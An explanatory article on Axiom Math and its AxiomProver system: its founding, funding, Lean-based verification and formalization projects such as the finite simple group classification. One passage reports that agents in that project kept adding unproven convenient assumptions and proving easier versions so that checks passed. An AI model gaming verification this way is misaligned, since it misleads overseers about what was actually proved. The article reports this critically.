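# Axiom Math: Carina Hong's company and its AI mathematician

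## What is Axiom Math, and who built and funded it?

Axiom Math is a company in Palo Alto, California, that builds AxiomProver, an AI system for doing mathematics. AxiomProver writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that lets a computer check every step. Carina Hong, then a student of law and mathematics at Stanford, founded the company in March 2025. A year later, it had raised $264 million from investors, most recently at a valuation of $1.6 billion.

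Axiom addresses the problem that language models produce arguments that read well but may be wrong. A serious proof can take hundreds of steps, and one bad step invalidates it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, told Fortune (2026) that models tend to cover the gaps in a long argument with plausible filler because, unlike human colleagues, they have no reputation to lose. A bad step sounds as confident as the good ones, and human experts may need months to find it in a long proof. Lean checks the proof by computer and either accepts or rejects it.

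### How Lean checks a proof

This is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```lean
theorem sum_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The text before `:=` is the statement that, for any natural numbers a and b, a + b equals b + a. The text after it is the proof, which here only cites `Nat.add_comm`, a theorem already in Lean's library. Lean's kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects finished proofs, works out what the theorem establishes for a and b, and accepts the proof because the result matches the statement. If someone changed only the statement, to a + b = b + a + 1, Lean would reject the proof.

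The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it. This suits AI well, because a model can try even unlikely proofs and the check will reject any that are wrong. But the kernel doesn't check whether the statement being proved is the one a mathematician intended.

Real proofs are much longer than one line. In *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*, a podcast from Madrona, one of the company's investors, Hong said most of AxiomProver's solutions to competition problems run to thousands of lines of Lean, and some of its research proofs to tens of thousands. They would be longer still without Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics already written and checked in Lean. Once a theorem is in Mathlib, any later proof can cite it, just as the example cites `Nat.add_comm`. People built Mathlib by hand, and Hong remembers them typing in the undergraduate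 textbooks around 2020, algebra first and then analysis.

That work is formalization, which means writing mathematics in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it. It is slow because ordinary papers skip many steps with phrases like "clearly" or "by a standard argument", and whoever formalizes the paper has to fill them in. In autoformalization, an AI system does this work from ordinary mathematical text. Hong told Thought Economics that autoformalization is at least as important as proving theorems.

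It is also hard because the world has orders of magnitude less Lean code than code in the general-purpose language Python, so general models had seen little Lean and wrote it badly. Generating examples to train a better model requires one that already writes Lean passably. TWIML AI Podcast's *Building an AI Mathematician with Carina Hong* (2025) lists this data gap among the core technical problems that Axiom faces. According to Hong, many researchers avoided the problem by training on textbooks and papers, which are plentiful. Axiom bet that it could generate the scarce Lean data instead.

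### The founder and the aim

Hong grew up in Guangzhou, China, and taught herself English as a child to read advanced mathematics textbooks, according to Ngo's *Building math AI startup* (2025). At MIT she studied mathematics and physics and wrote nine papers on number theory, combinatorics, probability and theoretical computer science. She won the Morgan Prize, the main American award for undergraduate research in mathematics, for this work. She went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship for a master's degree in neuroscience, and in 2024 she enrolled at Stanford for a joint law degree and doctorate in mathematics. A friend introduced her to Lean, according to Madrona's *Axiom Math and the Founders Who Work at the Frontier*.

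Hong met Shubho Sengupta, an AI researcher at Meta, by chance in a coffee shop near Stanford. They talked for hours about what a model specialized in mathematics might do. Sengupta became Axiom's chief technology officer. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025) calls him a co-founder, while Ngo describes him as the first hire, and the investors' announcements name only Hong as founder.

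Work began in July 2025, four months after the founding. Hong dates the start to the week of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, when the staff had folding tables and camping chairs and had not written any software. The company launched publicly at the end of September 2025, though Thought Economics incorrectly gives the year as 2024.

Axiom's stated mission is to build a self-improving, superintelligent reasoner, starting with an AI mathematician. Hong told Thought Economics that the design includes a prover that finds full proofs and a conjecturer that proposes new statements for the prover to attempt. A knowledge base records what mathematicians already know, so that the system can tell new results from old ones. Autoformalization connects these parts by translating mathematics from human prose into Lean. In principle, the conjecturer and the prover could keep generating work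 for each other, and the system would improve from its own output. Hong acknowledged that conjecturing remains an open research problem, because a computer can't check whether a conjecture is right the way it can check a proof.

Hong's reasons for starting with mathematics are partly practical. Physical experiments take time, whereas a computer can check a proof, so researchers can try something, fail and try again quickly. She also expects skill in mathematics to transfer, first to programming, then to chip design and even to the more rule-bound parts of law. Most of the commercial case depends on this transfer, which was a forecast when she raised her first money.

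### The hires from Meta, and two results that came with them

Hong recruited early from FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab. She explained on the Madrona podcast that Google, OpenAI and Meta had each begun good work on machine-checked proof but didn't sustain it. At Meta, she said, part of the team left to found the French company Mistral, and the researchers who stayed did not feel that the company supported AI for mathematics. "So they came to Axiom," she said. Hong was speaking as a founder to an investor, and her account understates the competition. Physics Today (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Harmonic and Math Inc. among the organizations now developing AI verification tools.

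Sengupta had spent eight years at Meta. *Toward Mathematical Superintelligence* (Girma and Erlich, 2025) credits him with leading the FAIR teams behind OpenGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and CrypTen, a tool for machine learning on encrypted data. Before that, he had worked on distributed training systems at Google and on basic software for Nvidia's graphics chips. Hugh Leather had applied deep learning to writing programs as early as 2017 and later built some of the first language models for compilers, the software that translates code into machine instructions. Aram Markosyan had led research on safety and fairness at FAIR.

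François Charton's earlier work was the closest to Axiom's aim. Starting in 2019, he trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on mathematical problems and showed that they could learn symbolic integration. Two of his later results have been confused with Axiom's work. Harvey (2025), in *Meet the 24-Year-Old Who Raised $64M to Build an AI Mathematician*, wrote that Axiom had solved a 130-year-old problem and refuted a 30-year-old conjecture, and The Neuron's *This 24-Year-Old Raised $64M to Build an AI Smarter Than the World's* (2025) credits Hong's team. The older problem concerns Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities that show a moving system to be stable, and the conjecture is from graph theory.

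Axiom produced neither result. Menlo Ventures' *AI Will Write All the Code. Mathematics Will Prove It Works* (2026) states that Charton obtained both at Meta, before joining Axiom, and Menlo, as a large shareholder, had reason to credit the company if it could. Hong also told Thought Economics that members of her team had "previously" disproved the conjecture. Girma and Erlich conflate the two results, as though disproving the conjecture had solved the century-old problem. AxiomProver did not yet exist, so the results are good evidence only about the people Hong hired.

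### Ken Ono

Ken Ono, the best-known mathematician on the staff, joined in December 2025 as the fifteenth employee, by The Standard's count. A number theorist at the University of Virginia and a former vice president of the American Mathematical Society, he is an authority on Srinivasa Ramanujan's work and had been Hong's mentor. He was initially sceptical of AI. In May 2025 he attended a meeting in Berkeley to write hard problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark for AI models, and found that one of OpenAI's models knew the literature of his own fields as well as a graduate student might after months of study. He told Physics Today that he spent that June and July depressed about what was left for him to do. He later decided that AI would take over the routine part of mathematicians' work and leave the inventive part to people, and he began to consider jobs in Silicon Valley.

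Ono said of his role, "I'm not an engineer. I can't write the code." He writes internal papers that explain to the engineers how mathematicians approach problems, and he devises problems and benchmarks to test the system's limits. He holds shares in Axiom and earns a salary close to his old one; he turned down higher offers from larger companies. Menlo Ventures announced that he had resigned a tenured professorship at Virginia, but three months later Physics Today reported, in an interview with Ono, that he had taken a leave of absence.

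The company was still small when he joined. It had about ten people in August 2025, seventeen in late December and more than thirty by March 2026, apparently the latest figure published by Axiom or its investors. In November 2026, Axiom's hiring page listed technical jobs in five locations but gave no headcount.

### The money

Around June 2025, The Information reported that Hong was seeking $50 million at a valuation of $300 million to $500 million, that B Capital was in talks to lead the round, and that Axiom had no product yet. Harmonic, a rival founded two years earlier with a similar pitch, had raised $75 million at a $325 million valuation the previous autumn. Investors were thus ready to value Axiom's plan about as highly as a company with a long head start.

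The seed round raised $64 million at a $300 million valuation. B Capital led it, and Greycroft, Madrona and Menlo Ventures joined. Ngo dates the closing to September 2025, but Hong had already described the round as "recently closed" on 6 August in *Axiom Math Update* (Hong, 2025), a notice on the Lean community's chat server. The company announced the round publicly in September. In August, Axiom had been at work for a few weeks and had no results to show. Hong has said that before a company has written any code, investors can only assess its people.

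In December 2025, before Axiom's second funding round, AxiomProver solved all twelve problems of that year's Putnam, the hardest undergraduate mathematics competition in North America. On 12 March 2026 Menlo Ventures announced that it was leading a $200 million Series A round at a valuation of $1.6 billion. That valuation is "post-money", meaning it includes the new cash, so the $200 million bought an eighth of the company. Matt Kraning, a partner at Menlo, joined the board. InforCapital names Greycroft, Madrona, B Capital and Toyota Ventures as the other investors. Harmonic had reached a valuation of $1.45 billion two months earlier, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, so investors were again valuing the two rivals similarly. Axiom does not seem to have announced a further round by the end of November 2026.

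### From hedge funds to software

The biggest change between the two rounds was Axiom's intended customer. In mid-2025 Hong was telling potential backers that Axiom would sell to hedge funds and quantitative traders, who need quick answers to hard mathematical questions about the value of assets. The company's legal name, Axiom Quant Inc., fits that plan. But in August she told the Lean community that "AI for mathematics is our one and only focus and priority." In September, Girma and Erlich still listed quantitative trading as the first use and software verification as the second. At the end of the year, Harvey's summary of an interview with Hong included both giving traders access to a first-rate AI mathematician and using AI to check old code and AI-written code in bulk.

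By March 2026, the case for investing in Axiom no longer involved traders. Menlo Ventures' argument for the Series A is entirely about software. Menlo argues that AI will soon write nearly all code and that nobody has verified it. The code usually works, but banks and power grids need more assurance than that. Engineers have long known how to prove a program correct, but the work took specialists with doctorates and about twenty lines of proof for each line of code, so only organizations such as NASA and Amazon's cloud business paid for it. Menlo puts that old market in the low single-digit billions of dollars a year. If AI makes the proofs cheap, the market expands to all the AI-written code that matters to anyone. Axiom calls its product "verified AI", meaning AI whose output comes with a machine-checked proof that it is correct. SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M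 to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) relays the promise that it will end hallucination "once and for all".

That is a bigger claim than anyone made for the trading business, and the people making it own part of the company. It holds only if skill at proving theorems carries over to programs and someone can write down precisely what a program is supposed to do. The change of customer makes some sense, because traders want fast answers and can tolerate some error, while chip designers already pay heavily for certainty. Hong said on the Madrona podcast that checking a chip takes three to four times as long as designing it and three to four times as many people, and she invited people who want to rebuild chip-design tools to join the company. Blockchain developers have also started using AXLE, the company's public service for checking and manipulating Lean proofs, without the company seeking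 them out.

On the same podcast, Hong said she was drawn to machine-checked proof by the chance to understand more, including the brain and the universe, so her own motive seems to have been neither trading nor software. Her interest goes back to 2022 or 2023, and she said it "has never been about hallucination", which she assumed people would bring under control one way or another. She calls code verification the first market and mathematics the company's DNA. The November 2026 posts on Axiom Math's home page support this description. They cover Faltings' theorem, the minimal model program, cluster algebras and Ramanujan's tau function, and none of their titles mentions software.

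## How does AxiomProver produce a checked proof, and does it improve itself?

In Hong's design, the conjecturer and the prover form a loop, and Lean provides the feedback by checking each proof. Axiom has documented in some detail how the system proves results, both for single theorems and for a 15,000-page proof. It has published much less about how the system sets its own problems and learns from the results.

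### Why Lean's verdict is useful for training

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics, scoring is the hard part. Human experts are slow, and another language model can mistake a fluent but wrong argument for a correct one. Checking only the final answer is easy, but a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and many theorems have no number to check. Lean can check the whole argument automatically, for any number of attempts.

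However, a yes-or-no verdict carries little information. If a model fails all of a thousand attempts at a problem, the verdicts don't show which attempt came closest, and if it passes all thousand, it has nothing left to learn from that problem. Training therefore needs a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time, which a good conjecturer could provide. Hong told Thought Economics that the system should test its own conjectures, for example by searching for counterexamples. That would remove many false statements but not pointless ones. A conjecturer could keep producing sums like 317 + 458 = 775, and Lean would accept a proof of each.

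### From a task file to two Lean files

Axiom's research papers from 2026 follow nearly the same procedure. People write the problem in ordinary mathematical language, add a short task file and name the version of Lean to use. AxiomProver returns two files. The first, `problem.lean`, holds the definitions and the statement, with a gap where the proof belongs. For the theorem that a + b = b + a, it would look like this:

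```lean
theorem sum_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The second file, `solution.lean`, repeats the statement and fills the gap.

Anyone can then paste the two files into AXLE, which compares them. According to *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv* (2026), this ensures that the solution proves what the problem file left open without changing any definitions. A changed definition can make a hard theorem trivial. If a solution file redefined "prime" to mean "odd", it could easily prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and the kernel would accept the proof. AXLE also rejects proofs that rely on unusual axioms, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*. AXLE can't check whether `problem.lean` says what the mathematicians meant, so somebody still has to read that file.

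Axiom opened AXLE to the public for free in March 2026. Besides checking proofs, its 14 tools can extract individual theorems from a file and repair some kinds of broken code without calling a language model, which is cheaper.

The input files people supply affect what the result means. For *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* (2026), people used an extra file to tell AxiomProver to assume the abc conjecture, a deep statement about the prime factors of a, b and their sum, along with a proposition from an earlier paper, so the computer-checked theorem is conditional on both. For *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), the system did not have to reprove the deep theorems the paper cites. It still wrote about 3,500 lines, more than 1,000 of them for one classical result the argument needed. By July the input could be very small. For *Record compositions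 of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026), people supplied one file with the statements of three theorems and no proofs.

In these papers, "autonomous" refers to the run between input and output. *Parity of $k$-differentials in genus zero and one* (2026) specifies that AxiomProver received no feedback, hints or corrections during the run. AxiomProver also marked one of the lemma's assumptions as unused, so the lemma holds without it, which is a slightly stronger result than the one requested.

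Ono told Axios that some open research problems took roughly 24 hours. On Reservoir, an online index of Lean packages, Axiom gives more exact figures for competition problems. A 340-line solution took 43 minutes and 2.9 million tokens, the fragments of text a language model processes. A 1,019-line solution took more than eight hours and 21 million tokens.

### A worked case: dead ends in digit walks

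A whole number is square-free if no perfect square above 1 divides it. For example, 51 is square-free because it is 3 × 17, but 56 is not, because 4 divides it. A square-free walk appends one digit at a time and keeps every number square-free, as in 5, 51, 519. In 2024 Steven Miller and four co-authors conjectured that some walk like this goes on forever, which remains unproved. *Dead Ends in Square-Free Digit Walks* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related question of how common dead ends are. A dead end is a square-free number that stops being square-free whichever of the ten digits is appended.

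About one number in 760 million is a dead end, far fewer than the one in 19,000 that a rough estimate gives. That estimate treats the number and its ten extensions as independent. About 61% of whole numbers are square-free (the exact proportion is 6/π²), so it multiplies 0.61 by ten factors of 0.39. But the extensions are consecutive numbers, and the square of any prime from 5 upwards can divide at most one of ten consecutive numbers, so a dead end needs the squares of several primes to rule out different digits at once. For 231546210170694222, the square of 2 rules out the digits 0, 4 and 8, and the squares of the seven primes from 3 to 19 rule out one digit each.

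AxiomProver received the question for numbers written in any base b, without the answer. Its task was to find the proportion of dead ends and prove the formula correct. Written for human readers, the formula is

$$c_{\text{dead}}(b)=\sum_{S\subseteq\{0,\dots,b-1\}}(-1)^{|S|}\prod_{p\ \text{prime}}\left(1-\frac{\nu_p(S)}{p^2}\right)$$

Here S is a set of digits, and ν_p(S) counts the remainders n, on division by p², for which p² divides either n itself or bn + d for some digit d in S. For each S, the product is the proportion of numbers that are square-free and stay square-free when any digit from S is appended. The sum removes every number that at least one digit keeps square-free. It starts with all square-free numbers, subtracts those that stay square-free when 0 is appended, then those that stay square-free when 1 is appended, and so on. It adds back the numbers it has subtracted twice,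 and continues correcting in this way until only dead ends remain. In base 10, there are 1,024 sets of digits to sum over.

AxiomProver had to write its own answer into `problem.lean` because the task was to find a formula. AXLE could confirm the proof but not that the answer was informative. It would also have accepted a file that defined the constant as "the proportion of dead ends", so a person had to check the answer.

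The authors wrote their paper by hand and posted it. The number theorist Kannan Soundararajan then told them that L. Mirsky had obtained the result in 1947. They had assumed that the 2024 paper reflected the current state of the question, but it doesn't mention Mirsky. They added a notice to the manuscript and decided not to submit it to a journal. The Lean proof is still correct, but the case is now weak evidence of discovery, since the result had been in print for almost 80 years and the system's models may have learned it, or the method, from their training text. Hong's design includes a knowledge base that is supposed to catch this kind of repetition.

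### Dozens of agents on one proof

Chen and colleagues chose their problem partly because they thought Mathlib already contained the background it needed. *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026) gives the same reason for its choice. Mathlib lacks the background for most of modern mathematics, so somebody has to formalize it first. In such cases, Axiom starts from a blueprint, which lists every definition and lemma of a large proof and what each depends on. Many agents then work on different parts at once, and the finished parts go into a shared codebase. The company's largest use of this method was the classification of finite simple groups, in October 2026.

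A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups much as whole numbers break down into primes. Under the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. The hard part was proving that nothing is missing from the list. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the human proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but it had a large gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled in 2004 with another 1,221 pages.

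A team at Tsinghua University had already started on the formalization. In early September, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reported for China Science Daily that the team's AI system had written 994,000 lines of Lean in about seven months and proved four of the key theorems. Zhou Yuan, a member of the team, said the full classification was still a very long way off. Axiom announced the full classification less than eight weeks later. About 1.2 million lines of Axiom's code come from Qiuzhen-CFSG, which is apparently the Tsinghua team's project.

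The most detailed account of the 24 days is *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart). On 1 October Axiom's staff drew up a blueprint with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, and the next day the first agents began claiming tasks from an issue list on the code-hosting site GitHub. Some agents split theorems into smaller ones, some searched for existing results, and others wrote proofs, reviewed statements or merged code. An agent that needed an unproved lemma could pass it to another agent. Mathematicians dealt with the worst obstacles, and engineers kept the system running.

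Early on, agents kept adding convenient assumptions to hard theorems and proving those versions instead. Lean accepted the proofs because they were valid, but nobody had proved the assumptions, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on them. Lean then became the bottleneck. Changing one basic theorem could force a recheck of everything built on it, so the engineers had to set up a shared store of results that Lean had already checked.

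By 10 October the agents had proved that the Monster exists and is simple. Three days later, dozens of agents wrote code all day and finished only one milestone. The remaining tasks were too big, and it was hard to tell whether a new lemma brought the goal closer. Staff cut the tasks into smaller pieces and made the agents explain how the pieces would combine to prove the theorem they needed. So people were managing the work throughout. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 human contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

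The result was 43.1 million lines of Lean with 2.05 million declarations. It contains no `sorry` and uses only Lean's standard axioms. According to 机器之心, the repository lists its review status as the team's own assessment, so at release outsiders had not yet checked whether the definitions match those in the literature.

### The errors in the published proof

Formalization also turned up mistakes in the human proof. Most were misprints, errors in tables or forgotten assumptions, but Axiom counts 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record that it had to resolve. By Machine Heart's account, these include slips of the pen and missing conditions, so 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) exaggerates when it calls all 34 major logical errors.

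Some were real mathematical errors. One lemma in Aschbacher and Smith's work claims that two quantities are equal, but an agent found a group for which one is 1 and the other is 2. Replacing the equality with an inequality fixed the lemma. But a later argument used the equality, so the team had to extend another part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

The most serious fault was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines a group G as unbalanced if O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G) for some involution t. Here O(H) is the largest normal subgroup of a group H with an odd number of elements, an involution is a non-identity element whose square is the identity, and the centralizer C(t) consists of the elements of G that commute with t. The theorem classifies the unbalanced groups. The classification of simple groups needs this result because it lets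 mathematicians identify a whole group from the structure around one involution.

Axiom had planned to follow John Walter's 1986 proof. Walter worked with a restricted family of groups and assumed that certain simple groups inside the centralizers of involutions always belong to it. An agent found a counterexample in PSL₂(49), a group built from two-by-two matrices with entries from a number system of 49 elements. This system has a symmetry of order two that fixes exactly 7 elements, which form a smaller number system. The centralizer of this symmetry contains PSL₂(7), which is not in Walter's family.

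The theorem is true, but Axiom needed another way to prove it. A newer, "second-generation" proof of the classification existed, but 虎嗅网 reports that Axiom avoided it because it would have added many new dependencies. The company instead consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the group theorists behind the original work. A theory Solomon published in 1976 suggested a new route. The agents followed it to prove and formalize a result that was new to group theory, "Preservation of simple tops", which gives conditions under which a simple group is preserved in passing from one subgroup to another. Together with known results, it proved the part of the Unbalanced Group Theorem that the classification uses.

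An agent found the error, human experts supplied the direction of the repair, and agents worked out the proof. After the project ended, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter way to prove the classification, using results from the older literature instead of the new theorem.

### Prime gaps and the Stacks Project

In August 2026 Axiom formalized the theorem that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by at most 246, which human mathematicians had proved in 2014. Like the classification, this project had a single target theorem, but the literature behind it is far smaller.

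The Stacks Project is an online reference work on algebraic geometry, about 7,500 pages long, which Johan de Jong of Columbia University started in 2005. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (4 November 2026) describes a library of some 16 million lines, also written by coordinated swarms of agents. The library is meant to be reused in other proofs. A proof in modern algebraic geometry may depend on a long chain of standard theorems, most of which weren't previously available in Lean. Agents and mathematicians can now import them. Each declaration carries the permanent tag of the passage it formalizes, which makes it easier to compare the two.

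The source also suited the method unusually well. In the Stacks Project every theorem has a proof, every assumption is explicit, and every step cites the passages it depends on, so the text already contained most of what a blueprint needs. This may be why the Lean version runs to about 2,100 lines per page, against nearly 2,900 for the classification, whose authors wrote for fellow specialists over several decades. Later in November Axiom announced formalizations of Faltings' theorem and the Weil conjectures, two major results that rely heavily on algebraic geometry.

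### The evidence on self-improvement

Axiom uses Lean's proof-checking results to train its models. Schneidman, Xin and Cummins (2026) report in *Releasing AXLE* that AXLE had already handled millions of requests inside the company, and they list "training our in-house AI models" first among its uses. This is the most direct public evidence that checked proofs feed back into the system, but it is limited because they don't specify whether the models learn from AxiomProver's own research proofs or from easier exercises, or how much the training helps.

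There is even less evidence that the system chooses its own questions. People picked the digit-walk problem and Fel's conjecture, and set the milestones for the classification. The agents did propose many lemmas as they broke theorems down, which takes some of the same skill as conjecturing, but always toward a goal that someone had given them. In November 2025, the TWIML AI Podcast presented the loop of conjecturing and proving as Axiom's vision. The company does not appear to have since published a theorem that AxiomProver both proposed and proved without a human choosing the subject.

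Axiom's *The mathematician's toolbox* describes a separate tool, Axplorer, which may be the closest public example of self-improvement. It searches for extreme mathematical objects, such as the graph with the most edges that contains no cycle of length four. Axplorer builds on PatternBoost, a method by Charton and others in which a model trains on the best examples found so far and then generates new ones to improve on. This is a loop of self-improvement, but a narrow one, and a person decides what it should maximize.

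AxiomProver's results grew during 2026, from single theorems in February to 43 million lines in October, but self-training is only one possible cause. Axiom also ran more agents, built better infrastructure and changed the models. 机器之心 reports that the classification used a changing mix of models that the company has not named. If some of them came from other developers, part of the improvement is due to those developers' work.

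Hong has argued that pairing ordinary language with Lean lets a system reach strong results with less computing power, and she cites Axiom's competition success on its seed money alone. The token counts for those problems partly test this claim, but they can't be converted into a cost without the size and price of the models. Axiom also doesn't appear to have disclosed how much computing power or money the classification took. Testing the claim of self-improvement would require training a fixed model on its own checked proofs and reporting how much it improves on unseen problems after each round. Axiom does not seem to have published such a test.

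## What has AxiomProver proved, and what did people contribute?

Competitions give the simplest evidence of what AxiomProver can do, because outsiders choose the problems and keep them secret until the contest begins. In research, people have usually chosen the question and written the paper, and AxiomProver's contribution has ranged from one key step to nearly the whole proof.

### Competitions and the leaderboard

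The Putnam exam of 6 December 2025 had twelve problems in two three-hour sessions. According to Axiom Math's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), an official proctor sent the company each set of problems after its session began. AxiomProver solved eight by the end of the exam and the other four over the following days.

The top score among the 4,335 students was 110 out of 120 and the median was 2, according to the organizers' announcement, MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). Each problem is worth ten points, so eight complete solutions would earn 80. But AxiomProver did not work under the students' rules. Students hand in their first six answers after three hours, while Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists 185 minutes for problem A2, which is included in the eight.

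The proofs were checked in Lean, not marked by Putnam graders. Zhao (2026) told the Lean community in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* that Axiom had also used SafeVerify, a tool that compares a finished proof with the original statement. Checking in Lean is stricter than human marking in one way, since proofs get no partial credit.

AxiomProver scored a perfect 42 on the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Scores like this no longer set specialized systems apart, because a Lean agent that uses only general-purpose models, including Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, also solved all twelve Putnam problems.

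The problems on the public Lean AI formalization leaderboard are harder. AxiomProver ranked first on 23 November 2026, with 264 problems solved, including Mostow's rigidity theorem, Milnor's "exotic" seven-dimensional sphere and the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved in 2025. The benchmark supplies the statements in Lean, so a system can't make a problem easier by misstating it. But most of the problems are known theorems, so the ranking measures formalization more than discovery. It also depends on which developers submit solutions and how much effort they put in.

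### Problems that people chose

In 2025 Axiom announced solutions to problems from the large collection left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The website that tracks the collection marks a problem as open if its maintainer doesn't know of a solution, and searches that year found solutions to several "open" problems in old papers. So the announcements are weak evidence of discovery, for the same reason the digit-walk result is.

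The Chen–Gendron conjecture is a stronger case, because Dawei Chen, who posed it with Quentin Gendron, brought it to Axiom. The two had studied k-differentials, which give a surface a flat geometry with cone-shaped points. Some of their results depended on the conjecture, an unproved statement about whole numbers, and Chen told Ono about it at a conference in January 2026.

For an odd number k, let m = (k − 1)/2. For a given n, the conjecture concerns the pairs of whole numbers b₁ and b₂ from 1 to m that add up to more than m and for which b₂ and n × b₁ leave the same remainder when divided by k. If neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k, it predicts that the number of pairs is even exactly when (k + 1)/4, rounded down, is even. For k = 7, the rounded number is 2, so the number of pairs should be even. For example, n = 1 gives two pairs, (2, 2) and (3, 3), and n = 2 gives none.

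AxiomProver received only the conjecture, with no hint about methods. According to *Parity of $k$-differentials in genus zero and one*, it found the step that people had missed, which was to connect the question to Jacobi symbols, a classical tool that assigns 1, −1 or 0 to a pair of numbers. It then reduced the count N to a difference between two sums:

$$N(n)=F(n+1)-F(n)$$

F(a) is the sum of the values of (a × i + m) / k, each rounded down to a whole number, for every whole number i from 1 to m.

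One of n and n + 1 is odd and the other is even. Classical facts about Jacobi symbols show that F is even at the odd number and that at the even number it has the parity the conjecture predicts, so the conjecture holds.

Lean checked only the equation for N. The conclusion also needs the argument about Jacobi symbols, which is about a page long and which readers have to check themselves. The paper's appendix therefore overstates what the equation covers when it describes it as equivalent to the number-theoretic content of the conjecture.

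Lean checked the whole argument for Fel's conjecture. The conjecture concerns sets like the amounts of postage you can make from stamps worth 3 and 5. You can't make 1, 2, 4 or 7, and 15 is the smallest amount you can make in two ways, as five 3s or three 5s. With more kinds of stamp, there are more of these coincidences, and they depend on one another. Algebraists study them as syzygies. Leonid Fel conjectured a family of formulas that connect the syzygies to the missing amounts. In the simplest case, 15² ÷ (2 × 3 × 5) and 4 + (3 + 5 − 1)/2 both equal 7.5, where 4 is the number of missing amounts.

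Axiom's staff chose the conjecture and gave it to AxiomProver in ordinary language, and the system produced the proof. The headline *Axiom.AI Just Solved a Math Problem No Human Could Crack* (Harvey, 2026) overstates the result, because the proof uses a standard tool, generating functions, and nobody knows how many mathematicians had seriously tried to prove the conjecture.

### Regular primes and the tau function

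The result on regular primes goes back to Ernst Kummer, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem for regular prime exponents in the 19th century. A prime p is regular if it divides none of the numerators of the Bernoulli numbers B₂, B₄, ..., Bₚ₋₃, which are fractions that appear throughout number theory. *Almost all primes are partially regular* proves that almost every prime passes this test up to index √p/(log p)^α, for any fixed α above 1/2. The prime 691 divides the numerator of B₁₂, so it isn't regular, but it is partially regular because the shorter test stops at index 10 or earlier for 691.

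The proof bounds the number of exceptions. Any prime that fails the test up to m must divide the product of the numerators of the Bernoulli numbers up to index m. The size of this product limits the number of different primes that can divide it to roughly a constant times m². Setting m = √X/(log X)^α gives at most about X/(log X)^(2α) exceptions up to X, far fewer than the about X/log X primes in that range.

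People stated the theorem, AxiomProver translated it into Lean and proved it, and people then wrote an exposition readable without the code. Lean did not check the paper's consequences for other areas, which rest on further known theorems. The new theorem is more modest than the "350-year-old question" advertised in Axiom Math's *Primes*. That question is apparently Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s.

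Ramanujan's tau function gives the coefficients 1, −24, 252, −1472 and so on in the expansion of the infinite product q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴⋯. Ignoring minus signs, some of these values are prime, including one with 26 digits. Xiong had earlier proved that at most 2/11 of primes can appear. Assuming the abc conjecture, *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* shows that the share of primes up to X that appear approaches zero as X grows, because their number is at most a constant times X^(13/22).

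The value τ(n) can be prime only when n is an even power of a prime p. Since τ(p²) = τ(p)² − p¹¹, a small prime value at p² requires a square unusually close to an eleventh power. The abc conjecture implies that such close pairs are rare. AxiomProver proved the estimates for p² and p⁴, and Xiong's work covers the higher powers.

After the first version appeared, Xiong also pointed out that the part taken from his work could be stronger, which improved the exponent from 9/10 to 13/22. Lean could not have prompted this improvement, because the weaker bound was also valid.

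The division of labour varied more in the autumn. Axiom Math's *Selected publications* describes a result on the Collatz problem, which asks whether every number reaches 1 if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. Lech Mazur had proved that a positive proportion of numbers reach 1 quickly. Axiom asked AxiomProver to formalize and improve Mazur's work, and AxiomProver found a sharper version by itself, with an explicit figure for the proportion. A conjecture of Bachmann and van Ittersum about polynomials in three variables took weeks of collaboration between people and AI. For a conjecture of Browning and Sawin about shapes defined by polynomials with random coefficients of 1 and −1, Axiom credits its mathematicians with the proof and AxiomProver with the formalization, which assumes results from the literature.

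### Journal publication

In May 2026 Axiom told Axios that five leading journals had accepted papers combining AxiomProver's proofs with articles by human authors. Axios did not name the journals. Axiom's post on regular primes now links to a journal version as well as the preprint. The July version of the Chen–Gendron paper includes thanks to a referee, and the tau paper includes thanks to several, so at least these papers have had outside review. Acceptance is useful evidence because referees judge whether a result is new and interesting, which Lean can't do.

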